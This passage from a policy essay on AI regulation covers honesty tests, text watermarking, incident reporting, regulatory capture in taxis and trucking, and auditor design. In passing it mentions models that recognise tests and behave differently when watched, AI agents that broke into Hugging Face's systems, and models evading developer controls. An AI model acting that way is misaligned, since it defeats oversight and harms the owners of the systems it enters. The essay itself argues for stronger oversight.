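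A law that requires developers to pass a named test of honesty is therefore especially brittle. Once the test is public, it may also end up in later models' training data. A better rule would require developers to provide evidence that a model behaves acceptably in use, report how often it appeared to recognise the tests, and compare its behaviour during and after testing. Inspectors could also run tests that the developer had not seen. These measures would not give a pass mark as clear as a limit in grams per mile, so a regulator would still have to use judgment.

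### Watermarks and labels

Legislators who worry about fake images and text often require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. One such mark is a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method for watermarking text. It uses each word to divide the possible next words into two lists, "green" and "red", and makes the model more likely to choose green words. About half the words used by a writer who doesn't know the lists will be green.

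In a text of 200 words, that means about 100 green ones, with a typical variation (one standard deviation) of about seven. If a detector finds 140, the excess is 5.7 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. If somebody then rewrites half of the text and the count falls to 120, the excess is only 2.8 standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 400 texts. A school that checked 10,000 honest essays using that lower threshold would wrongly accuse about 25 students.

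Watermarks work for a company that wants to use them, but they work poorly against anyone who wants to remove them. Google tested its watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses in 2024, and users noticed no loss of quality. But Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a determined user can strip out any watermark without spoiling the text or image. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermark off. Labels stored alongside an image as data disappear when somebody takes a screenshot.

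A law that named the green-list method would have been out of date within a year or two. The EU's AI Act instead requires machine-readable marks that are effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". This leaves the method open, but feasibility is a vague standard. Legislators could make it firmer by requiring a free public detector and setting a minimum share of a company's unedited output that the detector must recognise and a maximum share of human work that it may wrongly flag. They should not treat the absence of a mark as proof that a person made something, because the people most intent on deceiving others are the most likely to remove the mark.

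### Duties that age well

A duty to report serious incidents depends much less on the technology. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the developer can report it whether the model used 10^24 or 10^27 operations. Reporting deadlines also don't become outdated as the technology changes. California and the EU vary theirs with the severity of the incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

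The definition of an incident can still be too narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition depends largely on death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, which the California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that future ones may not be. A broader rule would cover any case in which a model entered a system without permission or evaded its developer's controls, whatever the damage. In November, California officials recommended wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety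 framework is getting even stronger*).

Reports also help legislators correct their other rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank usually sceptical of regulation, makes much the same point in the law's favour in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

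A right of access for inspectors also stays useful as the technology changes, because inspectors can change their questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, it asked the company more than two dozen questions and saw a draft of an internal review (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). Much of the evidence was not public, and no statute could have listed it in advance. Anthropic has since said, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That arrangement is voluntary, and the company decides which evaluators to admit. A law could give the same access to inspectors whom the company does not choose. It could define that access by purpose, covering any record or system that bears on safety,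 so that a developer could not refuse a request merely because the technology was new.

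## How hard captured rules are to undo

Capture would be a weaker objection to acting early if legislators could easily repeal captured rules, because they could try a rule, see who gained from it and correct it. Some bad rules disappear within months and others last for decades, depending largely on who would lose from repeal.

### The transitional gains trap

Many government programmes meant to help an industry seem to leave its members no better off than anyone else. Tullock (1975) explained in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that the firms already in the industry when the programme began had collected the whole gain. Later owners paid a price that included the value of the programme's benefits, so they earned only a normal return but would still lose heavily if the programme ended.

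Taxi licences are the usual example. Suppose a city caps the number of taxis, and each licence brings in $50,000 a year more than its holder could earn without the cap. Investors who want a 5 per cent return will pay $1 million for a licence. A driver who got one free when the cap began can sell it for that amount. If the buyer borrowed the money at 5 per cent, the interest is $50,000 a year, which uses up all the extra income. If the city then abolishes the cap, the buyer loses that income and still owes $1 million.

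Carden and Moore (2025) point out in *The transitional gains trap* that the people who defend a privilege may therefore be earning no more than a competitive return from it. Taxi drivers who rent a licence do worse, keeping very little after they pay the owner, according to the DC Office of the Chief Financial Officer's *Taxicab Briefing Note*.

New York capped its taxi licences, called medallions, in 1937 because officials thought too many taxis were crowding the streets and depressing drivers' earnings. Medallions were worth so little at first that some owners let theirs lapse. According to the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), the average price was $2,500 after the Second World War and reached $100,000 by 1985. In March 2014 one type sold for an average of $1.16 million. Mayor Ed Koch tried and failed to issue more medallions in 1985. The city later gained its own interest in high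 prices, since it raised about $359 million by auctioning 400 medallions in 2013 and 2014.

By 2011, repealing New York's restrictive taxi licensing would have been extremely expensive for owners. Rubin (2011), in *New York Taxis*, put the total at about $13 billion, based on 13,237 taxis at $1 million each. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, had already called the harm from restrictive licensing "usually irreversible".

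In principle, a city could buy the owners out. Suppose the cap costs riders $60,000 a year per taxi, which is more than the owner gains because some people cannot find a taxi at all. If the city borrowed $1 million at 5 per cent to pay off the owner, the interest would be $50,000 a year, $10,000 less than riders would gain. But New York would have had to borrow $13 billion, and taxpayers who never took taxis would have objected. Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, sees no general economic case for compensation, though fairness may justify it for some owners. She argues that any compensation should be money rather than continued protection.

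New York never repealed its cap. Uber and similar companies got around it by registering their cars as ones that passengers book in advance, which the cap did not cover. By early 2018 they were providing about 600,000 trips a day, twice as many as the medallion taxis. The average medallion price had fallen to $164,518 by November 2019, and more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy. Reckless lending had made the losses worse. One driver who earned about $30,000 a year had signed a loan in 2014 that required him to pay $1.7 million. The city responded in 2018 by capping app-based cars as well, through a pause on new licences.

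### How Congress ended the airline and trucking controls

Trucking permits worked much like taxi medallions, yet Congress made them almost worthless in 1980. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications between 1975 and 1980 to explain how the dispersed interests of passengers and shippers defeated well-organised companies and unions. They gave much of the credit to ideas, agency leadership and competition between politicians.

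By the mid-1970s, economists of different political views agreed that these controls raised prices. The low fares within California and Texas gave politicians an example that voters could understand. Liberals could present deregulation as consumer protection, conservatives could present it as smaller government, and both could present it as a way to fight inflation.

Presidents Ford and Carter then appointed reformers to the agencies. Alfred Kahn, who became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, approved discount fares and opened routes before Congress changed the law. The Interstate Commerce Commission also began to grant trucking permits more freely. These changes left the industries with less to gain by blocking a deregulation bill. If a trucker's permit was worth $100,000 under the old policy but the commission was going to cut its value to $20,000 anyway, defeating the bill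 would save the trucker only $20,000.

Politicians also competed for credit. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline fares in 1975, and Ford and Carter proposed reforms. Kennedy and Carter, who became rivals for the Democratic presidential nomination, both backed trucking deregulation.

McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* raises the possibility that economic conditions, rather than economists, caused the change. The airlines had spent much of their gains from regulation on extra flights, so they had little left to defend, and United, the largest, came to support deregulation. But this explanation fits trucking poorly, because permits were still valuable and the companies and the drivers' union fought hard to keep the controls. Sam Peltzman, who had extended Stigler's theory of regulation, acknowledged in 1989 that trucking was difficult to reconcile with it.

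So a determined government can take away a valuable privilege without compensating its owners. But the airline controls lasted 40 years before the government ended them, and the trucking controls lasted 45.

### How long laws usually last

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often legislators undo their mistakes. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that people think government programmes are immortal because they notice only those that survived.

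Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, measured persistence more systematically by comparing policies that narrowly won American state referendums with those that narrowly lost. A policy that gets 51 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49 per cent, so a large difference between the two groups decades later is probably due to the result of the vote. His data covered more than 800 state policies since 1900, according to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

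After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in operation, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but few did after that. Supporters often try again soon after a defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that towns that narrowly rejected a land conservation measure held about 0.5 more such referendums afterwards. Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. He found no sign that, as Tullock's theory might suggest, policies last by creating their own supporters.

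These results suggest that voters are unlikely to correct a captured AI law quickly. They also count against waiting, because a safeguard that narrowly fails may not get another serious chance for decades. But the study did not separate captured rules from others, and it counted a policy as surviving if some version of it remained, so an industry could weaken a law considerably without affecting that measure. Freitas-Groff also looked at a smaller sample of bills in Congress, where failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. AI laws may be more like those bills, since legislators can easily bargain over thresholds, deadlines and penalties.

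Federal programmes change more often than the referendum results suggest. Christopher Berry and William Howell followed 2,059 programmes created between 1971 and 2003. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of being altered or ended, including a 1 per cent chance of being ended, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. At 4.5 per cent a year, about 37 per cent of programmes would change or end within a decade, but only about 10 per cent would end. Changes were more common when control of Congress passed to the other party. Programmes that survived about ten years were less likely to be altered or ended after that, partly because interest groups and officials had built up around them.

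Very young agencies may be fairly safe too. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of termination did not simply fall with age. They argue that politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn how it performs. A new AI regulator might therefore face little threat for a few years before the most serious attempt to abolish it.

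Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws written by diverse coalitions than those written by strong, unified ones. An AI law that needs votes from both parties might therefore be easier to revise, but amendments can weaken safeguards as well as remove favours to industry.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The law would have required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Companies that used these systems would also have had to assess their effects.

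Governor Jared Polis signed the Act "with reservations", warning that its complicated requirements could hamper innovation and competition (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Businesses complained about the Act's breadth, its burden on Colorado businesses that adopted AI, and uncertainty over how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026.

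Pressure also came from outside the state. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and xAI challenged the Act in federal court. Colorado's attorney general then said he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a wider concern about overregulation and cites the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own AI Act as another sign of it.

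On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law drops the required impact assessments. It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining rules mostly concern transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. They take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement still covers many uses of AI.

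This looks like corrosive capture, because companies opposed a rule and legislators weakened it, but it is hard to say how much of the change the companies caused. The governor had doubts from the day he signed the original Act, and the federal government was also pressing states to retreat from AI regulation. The public may not have lost much if the Act was as hard to comply with as its critics said. Elected legislators also made the change openly, and Carpenter and Moss are reluctant to call that capture.

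The Act was unusually easy to undo because it had not taken effect. Companies had not yet built their products around it, consumers had not used their rights under it, and no court had enforced it. The EU's Digital Omnibus likewise postponed most high-risk requirements just before they were due to apply. California's SB 53, which imposes lighter requirements on fewer companies and took effect within months of its passage, has so far survived, and state officials have proposed widening its incident reporting.

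### Do protective rules last longer?

If legislators quickly loosen rules that burden incumbents but keep rules that protect them, early regulation could leave the public with leading companies that are loosely regulated and shielded from competition. Stigler's reasoning about concentrated interests gives some reason to expect this. Incumbents will lobby against rules that burden them and for rules that keep competitors out, while those competitors may be too small to lobby or may not exist yet.

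| Rule | In force | Main effect on established firms |
|---|---|---|
| New York taxi cap | Since 1937 | Protected licence owners |
| Trucking entry controls | 1935–1980, 45 years | Protected truckers |
| Airline entry controls | 1938–1978, 40 years | Protected existing airlines |
| National Industrial Recovery Act codes | 1933–1935, about two years | Restricted competition |
| Seat-belt interlock | 1973–1974, 14 months | Burdened carmakers |
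| Clean Air Act limits on new cars | Since the 1970s, with delays and changes | Burdened carmakers |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Never | Would have burdened AI developers and users |

The longest-lived protections and the quickest repeals fit the pattern, but the table also contains exceptions. The Supreme Court ended the industrial codes after two years, and carmakers still face emission limits they once called impossible. Angry drivers as well as carmakers brought down the interlock. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics but did not compare rules that protect incumbents with rules that burden them. The asymmetry is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

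A rule can also change from a burden into a protection, as the cotton dust limits may have done for large textile mills. AI developers might similarly resist a safety rule at first and defend it ten years later, when newcomers would have to pay costs that the established developers had already covered. Audit firms would also have reason to defend compulsory audits, which they would be paid to perform.

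A reporting duty does not give a developer a permit to sell, but a rule that kept competitors out could raise the price of the developer's shares. If the rule added $2 billion a year to a company's profit and investors valued each dollar of yearly profit at $20, the company would be worth $40 billion more. People who bought shares at the higher price, including employees and pension funds, would lose from repeal even if they had never lobbied for the rule. A licensing system would therefore be much more likely than a law like SB 53 to create Tullock's trap.

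Repeal may also come too late to restore competition. After airlines were deregulated in 1978, a new airline could lease planes, hire crews and compete on a single route. But an AI developer that had waited five years for a licence might have no customers or researchers left, while the protected companies had trained several generations of models. A barrier could therefore decide which companies led the market even if it lasted only five years, compared with 40 for the airline controls.

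## Designing early rules to resist capture

Repeal may come too late to undo the damage from a captured rule, so legislators who act early have reason to make capture difficult from the start. Several design features can help, but each has a drawback, and some make others harder to use.

### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Opponents of a captured rule normally have to assemble a majority to repeal it, but with a sunset clause, the firms that benefit from the rule have to assemble a majority to keep it. Congress used this method in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes in 1981 and over fares in 1983, and closed the board at the end of 1984.

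Firms that benefit from a rule can often win the vote to renew it, though. Many American states put expiry dates on the boards that license occupations. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Official reviews had recommended ending licensing more often than that, but legislators usually kept the licences.

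A sunset clause also lets opponents end a sound rule by delaying a vote. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorist attacks. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired.

This danger is more serious if the closing-window argument is right and AI companies are gaining power every year. A safeguard passed in 2027 with a five-year limit would then come up for renewal in 2032, when the companies would be better able to block it.

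A scheduled review avoids this problem because the rule stays in force while officials examine it. The yearly recommendations on California's SB 53 work this way, and must consider new technology, international standards and the views of different groups (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of SB 315 that one chamber passed before the final law, officials would recommend updates every year from 2029. But legislators can ignore such recommendations. As a compromise, a law could set an expiry date only for the parts that exclude people, such as a limit on who may audit a developer, and keep the parts that protect the public in force until legislators repeal them.

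### Separating promotion from oversight

An agency that must promote an industry has a reason to overlook its dangers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before Congress split it. The United Kingdom made a similar separation for lawyers in 2007. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes how the Law Society, which both represented and regulated solicitors, had to hand regulation to a separate body. A new public board approves the regulators and can intervene if they fail.

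Separating regulation from promotion does not help much if the regulator delegates its work to the industry. In 1996 Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the main duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA relied on aircraft makers' own employees to check designs. Until 2004 the FAA appointed these employees, who reported directly to it. Under a later programme, companies such as Boeing chose and managed them. A government investigation in 2015 found that one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 of them had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

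All three federal AI bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose instead a new expert agency that would cover competition and data protection as well as AI safety. AI developers would find it harder to dominate an agency that also had to answer to other industries and their critics. But Congress might take years to create the new agency, and a regulator inside the Commerce Department could start sooner.

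### Budgets, pay and later jobs

An agency that can't afford its own experts has to rely on the industry's. Fees from companies can give it a steadier budget than yearly votes in the legislature, but the companies may gain influence over how it spends the money. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. The companies and the FDA negotiate the terms every five years, including the deadlines by which the FDA promises to finish its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data.

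Illinois reduces this risk by charging large frontier developers the cost of administering its law, without negotiating over how the agency does its work. The version of the bill that one chamber passed would make each developer pay a "pro rata share" but does not specify how to calculate it. Suppose the cost is $10 million a year and six developers have combined revenue of $100 billion. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay about $1.7 million if the six split the cost equally, but $50,000 if they paid in proportion to revenue.

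Money also helps an agency keep the people it hires. Some American financial regulators can pay more than the standard federal pay scale, and an AI regulator would need at least the same freedom. It still could not match the pay at a company whose engineers own valuable shares, so some of its staff would leave for the industry.

The evidence is mixed on how much it harms regulation when regulators later take jobs in industry. A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies had mostly enforced the rules more aggressively. These lawyers may have wanted to show future employers how skilled they were.

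Barring officials from working for a regulated company for a year or two after they leave the agency would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also discourage some experts from joining, so a ban of five or ten years could leave the agency more dependent on the companies' knowledge. A narrower rule could bar officials from deciding cases about a company with which they are discussing a job and, after they leave, from working on matters they handled at the agency.

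### Public records of contacts and drafts

If an agency publishes its meetings with companies and successive drafts of a rule, outsiders can see what the companies asked for and which passages changed afterwards. In 2011, Wendy Wagner and two colleagues used such records to study 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Before the government published a proposed rule, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with officials about it, while public-interest groups averaged fewer than one.

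The records made this imbalance visible but did not correct it. Companies can also move sensitive conversations to dinners or private phones. Full publication may also make a developer less willing to describe a security flaw, because competitors and potential attackers could read about it. An agency could publish the date, participants and subject of each meeting immediately, while keeping technical details confidential for a limited time. Requests to change a rule would not need that confidentiality.

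### Public-interest groups with enforceable rights

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy, which they called tripartism, in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A public-interest group would join the agency and the company as a third participant. The group could see everything the agency sees, take part in negotiations, and sue or prosecute under the same rules as the agency. A company that had won over the agency would also have to win over the group. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the company might lose its place.

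Some American states pay consumer advocates to represent households when electricity and telephone companies ask to change their prices. In a 2009 study of Florida, the economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements involving the state's advocate accounted for about three-quarters of the rate reductions since 1976. The regulator might have ordered some of these reductions anyway, but the settlements show that a funded advocate can negotiate effectively.

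Choosing the groups would be harder for AI than for electricity, because the public has no single interest as clear as lower bills. One group might worry most about catastrophic accidents, and another about discrimination or open-weight models. Some AI safety groups have also received money from donors who invested in AI companies. A law could fund two or more groups for fixed terms and require them to disclose their donors. If it gave them the right to sue, it should also let courts dismiss weak cases quickly, since a well-funded developer could afford repeated lawsuits more easily than a newcomer.

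### Several enforcers

A company that has captured one agency may still face other enforcers, as Teachout argues. Illinois makes little use of this protection because only its attorney general can sue over violations of SB 315.

Adding enforcers can be expensive for companies, though. If ten states each required a different report at a cost of $100,000, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it on reports. Exempting small firms, as the state frontier laws mostly do, would prevent this. States could also accept the same paperwork while each keeps its own power to enforce. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting an approved federal standard at least as demanding as its own. Under the version of the bill one chamber passed, a developer that declared it would use the federal standard and then broke it would also be violating Illinois law.

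Medical device regulators have tried a similar approach. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one audit of a manufacturer's quality controls, and the programme's officials watch some audits to check the auditors' work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield argue that a company that has captured one of these governments is unlikely to capture all five. That protects the public only if each government keeps checking the audits, since a shared auditor's mistake affects every country that relies on that auditor.

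### Regulatory markets

Governments could also license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services, as Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark's company, Anthropic, would be among those regulated.

The system would work as follows:

1. The government sets the result it wants. For AI, this might be high confidence that a model does not help terrorists to make biological weapons.
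2. Private firms develop their own methods of achieving that result, and a public panel of experts decides which firms deserve a licence.
3. Each developer must choose and pay one of the licensed firms, but it may switch to another.
4. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, not on how lenient they are. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract investors, as well as engineers who would not work for a government, and this to lead to better testing methods. A public agency could also supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. The private regulators might report a rival that won customers by being lenient.

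The main risk is that developers choose a lenient regulator anyway, as happened with credit ratings. Investors used to pay the agencies that rated how likely borrowers were to repay. In the 1970s the borrowers began to pay instead, while financial rules increasingly required them to have a rating. The agencies later gave high ratings to many risky mortgage investments, which collapsed in 2008. The government could not realistically threaten to withdraw its approval of the agencies, because two of them dominated the market and so many rules depended on their ratings.

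Frontier AI could have the same problem because it has so few developers. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three companies to regulate could not support much competition. They also accept that governments would need their own experts and enough money to supervise the private regulators.

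Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how a government should pay private regulators on top of what developers pay them. In the model, rewarding regulators for each violation they catch works badly. Suppose a thorough regulator spends $1 million more than a careless one, and the government pays $3 million for each violation caught. If developers can see that a regulator is thorough, they will follow the rules. The regulator then catches no violations and has no reward to cover the extra $1 million, so it becomes careless, and developers start breaking the rules again.

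Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that miss a violation they should have caught. In the same example, a thorough regulator that receives $3 million keeps $2 million after its extra costs. A careless one keeps all $3 million unless the government discovers that it missed a violation. Being thorough pays better if the chance of discovery is more than one in three. The government therefore has to find at least some violations without the private regulator's help, which is hard when nobody yet knows how to test for the danger.

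### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could close plants that broke the limits and disqualify dishonest auditors.

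These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one could cost around 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it.

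The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers repeated 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

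Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 per cent reduction, almost all of it from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants that were only slightly over a limit, so those plants had little reason to improve. Better audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

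Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution rose when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. A higher fee alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the money and still filed a false report. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

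In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved a reform based on the experiment but did not put it into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor companies can choose them, and the plants pay a fixed price.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois will require yearly audits. Latham & Watkins notes that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year.

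| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, at an agreed price |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Independent engineers, for a fifth of readings | No routine repeat audit |
| Reward for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | None |
| What the auditor examines | Measured pollution | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety framework |

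The scope of an audit matters as much as who pays for it. A developer with an undemanding safety framework could pass an audit by following it, however honest the auditor. The developer may also stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for anyone else to check the audit later.

Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat system by having officials draw the auditor from a list and pay a standard fee out of a charge on developers. California must set up such a list by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A separate law, SB 813, creates a framework for organisations that assess AI models, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes as voluntary. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade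 association, opposed them because AI standards were still developing.

Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder than assigning them to textile plants. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have experience in both auditing and AI safety, and an auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A three-year term that neither side could renew would give the auditor longer to use what it learned, while removing its hope of being rehired. Officials would also need to exclude auditors who worked for a competing developer.

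### A sample duty to report incidents

The sketch below applies these features to a duty on large AI developers to report serious incidents. The revenue threshold and deadlines come from the Illinois law, but the rest is illustrative.

1. **Who must report.** The duty covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates. The revenue limit rises with inflation.
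2. **What they must report.** Developers report any case in which a model causes death or serious injury, enters a computer system without permission, or evades its developer's controls, whatever the damage.
3. **Deadlines.** A developer has 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger and 72 hours otherwise. It can correct the report later without a penalty for honest mistakes.
4. **Where reports go.** Developers send one form to a safety office that has no duty to promote AI. The office passes it to other states that accept the same form, and each state keeps its power to enforce its own law.
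5. **What the public sees.** The office publishes a summary within 60 days. A developer can ask it to withhold trade secrets or security details, but the office decides. The Illinois text that one chamber passed instead exempts individual reports from public records requests and provides for a yearly summary without names.
6. **Checks.** The office assigns each developer a qualified verifier for three years. The verifier searches a sample of internal records for incidents that the developer did not report, and a second verifier repeats a fifth of these searches.
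7. **Money and staff.** Developers pay for the office and the verifiers in proportion to their revenue. The office can pay more than the normal government scale, and its staff may not join a developer they supervised for one year after leaving.
8. **Lobbying.** The office publishes its meetings about changes to the rules, along with the drafts and written requests it receives. It also pays two public-interest groups to comment on them.
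9. **Enforcement.** The attorney general can seek fines. If the attorney general does not act within 90 days, either group can ask a court to order a missing report, but it cannot claim damages.
10. **Review.** The legislature must vote on proposed changes every three years, and the reporting duty stays in force until it passes a new law. The rules on who may act as a verifier expire after five years unless it renews them.

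The sixth clause would be the hardest to carry out because a verifier, unlike a pollution auditor who can take a new sample of waste water, cannot find an incident that the developer never noticed or recorded. The office would therefore also need reports from employees, customers and victims. It could place a few realistic test incidents in the records and pay verifiers an accuracy bonus based on how many they found, as long as it kept the tests separate from real reports.

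## Weighing the risk of capture against the risk of delay

Well-designed rules make capture less likely but cannot rule it out. A legislator must therefore choose between accepting some risk of capture now and waiting in the hope of writing better rules later. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for forests, factories and pollution.

### Option value

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland worth $130 million. The forest is worth $200 million if its plants turn out to be medically useful and $20 million if they do not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Its average value is $110 million, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should clear it. But biologists could survey the plants within a year, and waiting would cost $10 million in lost crops. After the survey, the government would keep the forest if it is worth $200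 million and otherwise clear it for $120 million. Waiting is therefore worth $160 million on average, $30 million more than clearing the forest at once.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this advantage, as did Claude Henry. Economists call it option value, or quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if prices fall, so it may do better to wait even when the factory looks profitable today. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two ideas are formally equivalent in a simple case.

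Waiting has this value only if the decision is hard to reverse and the delay brings useful information. Without the survey, waiting would only lose the government $10 million of crops. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also cautions that this value may be small. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

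*The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) compares passing a law to making an irreversible investment. Legislators are unsure how well a law will work, cannot recover the cost of making it if it fails, and can usually postpone it. In later work on the timing of rules, Fagan and Khan write that delay is worthwhile in that model when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and its immediate benefits are small.

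AI meets these conditions only in part. Research may answer today's questions about AI while new models raise others, so legislators in 2030 might be no more certain than they are now. The immediate benefits of a rule are not small if a serious accident could happen soon. The 2004 paper also allows for legislators learning from the law itself. For example, a law that requires incident reports gives them information they would not get by waiting.

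### When waiting is irreversible too

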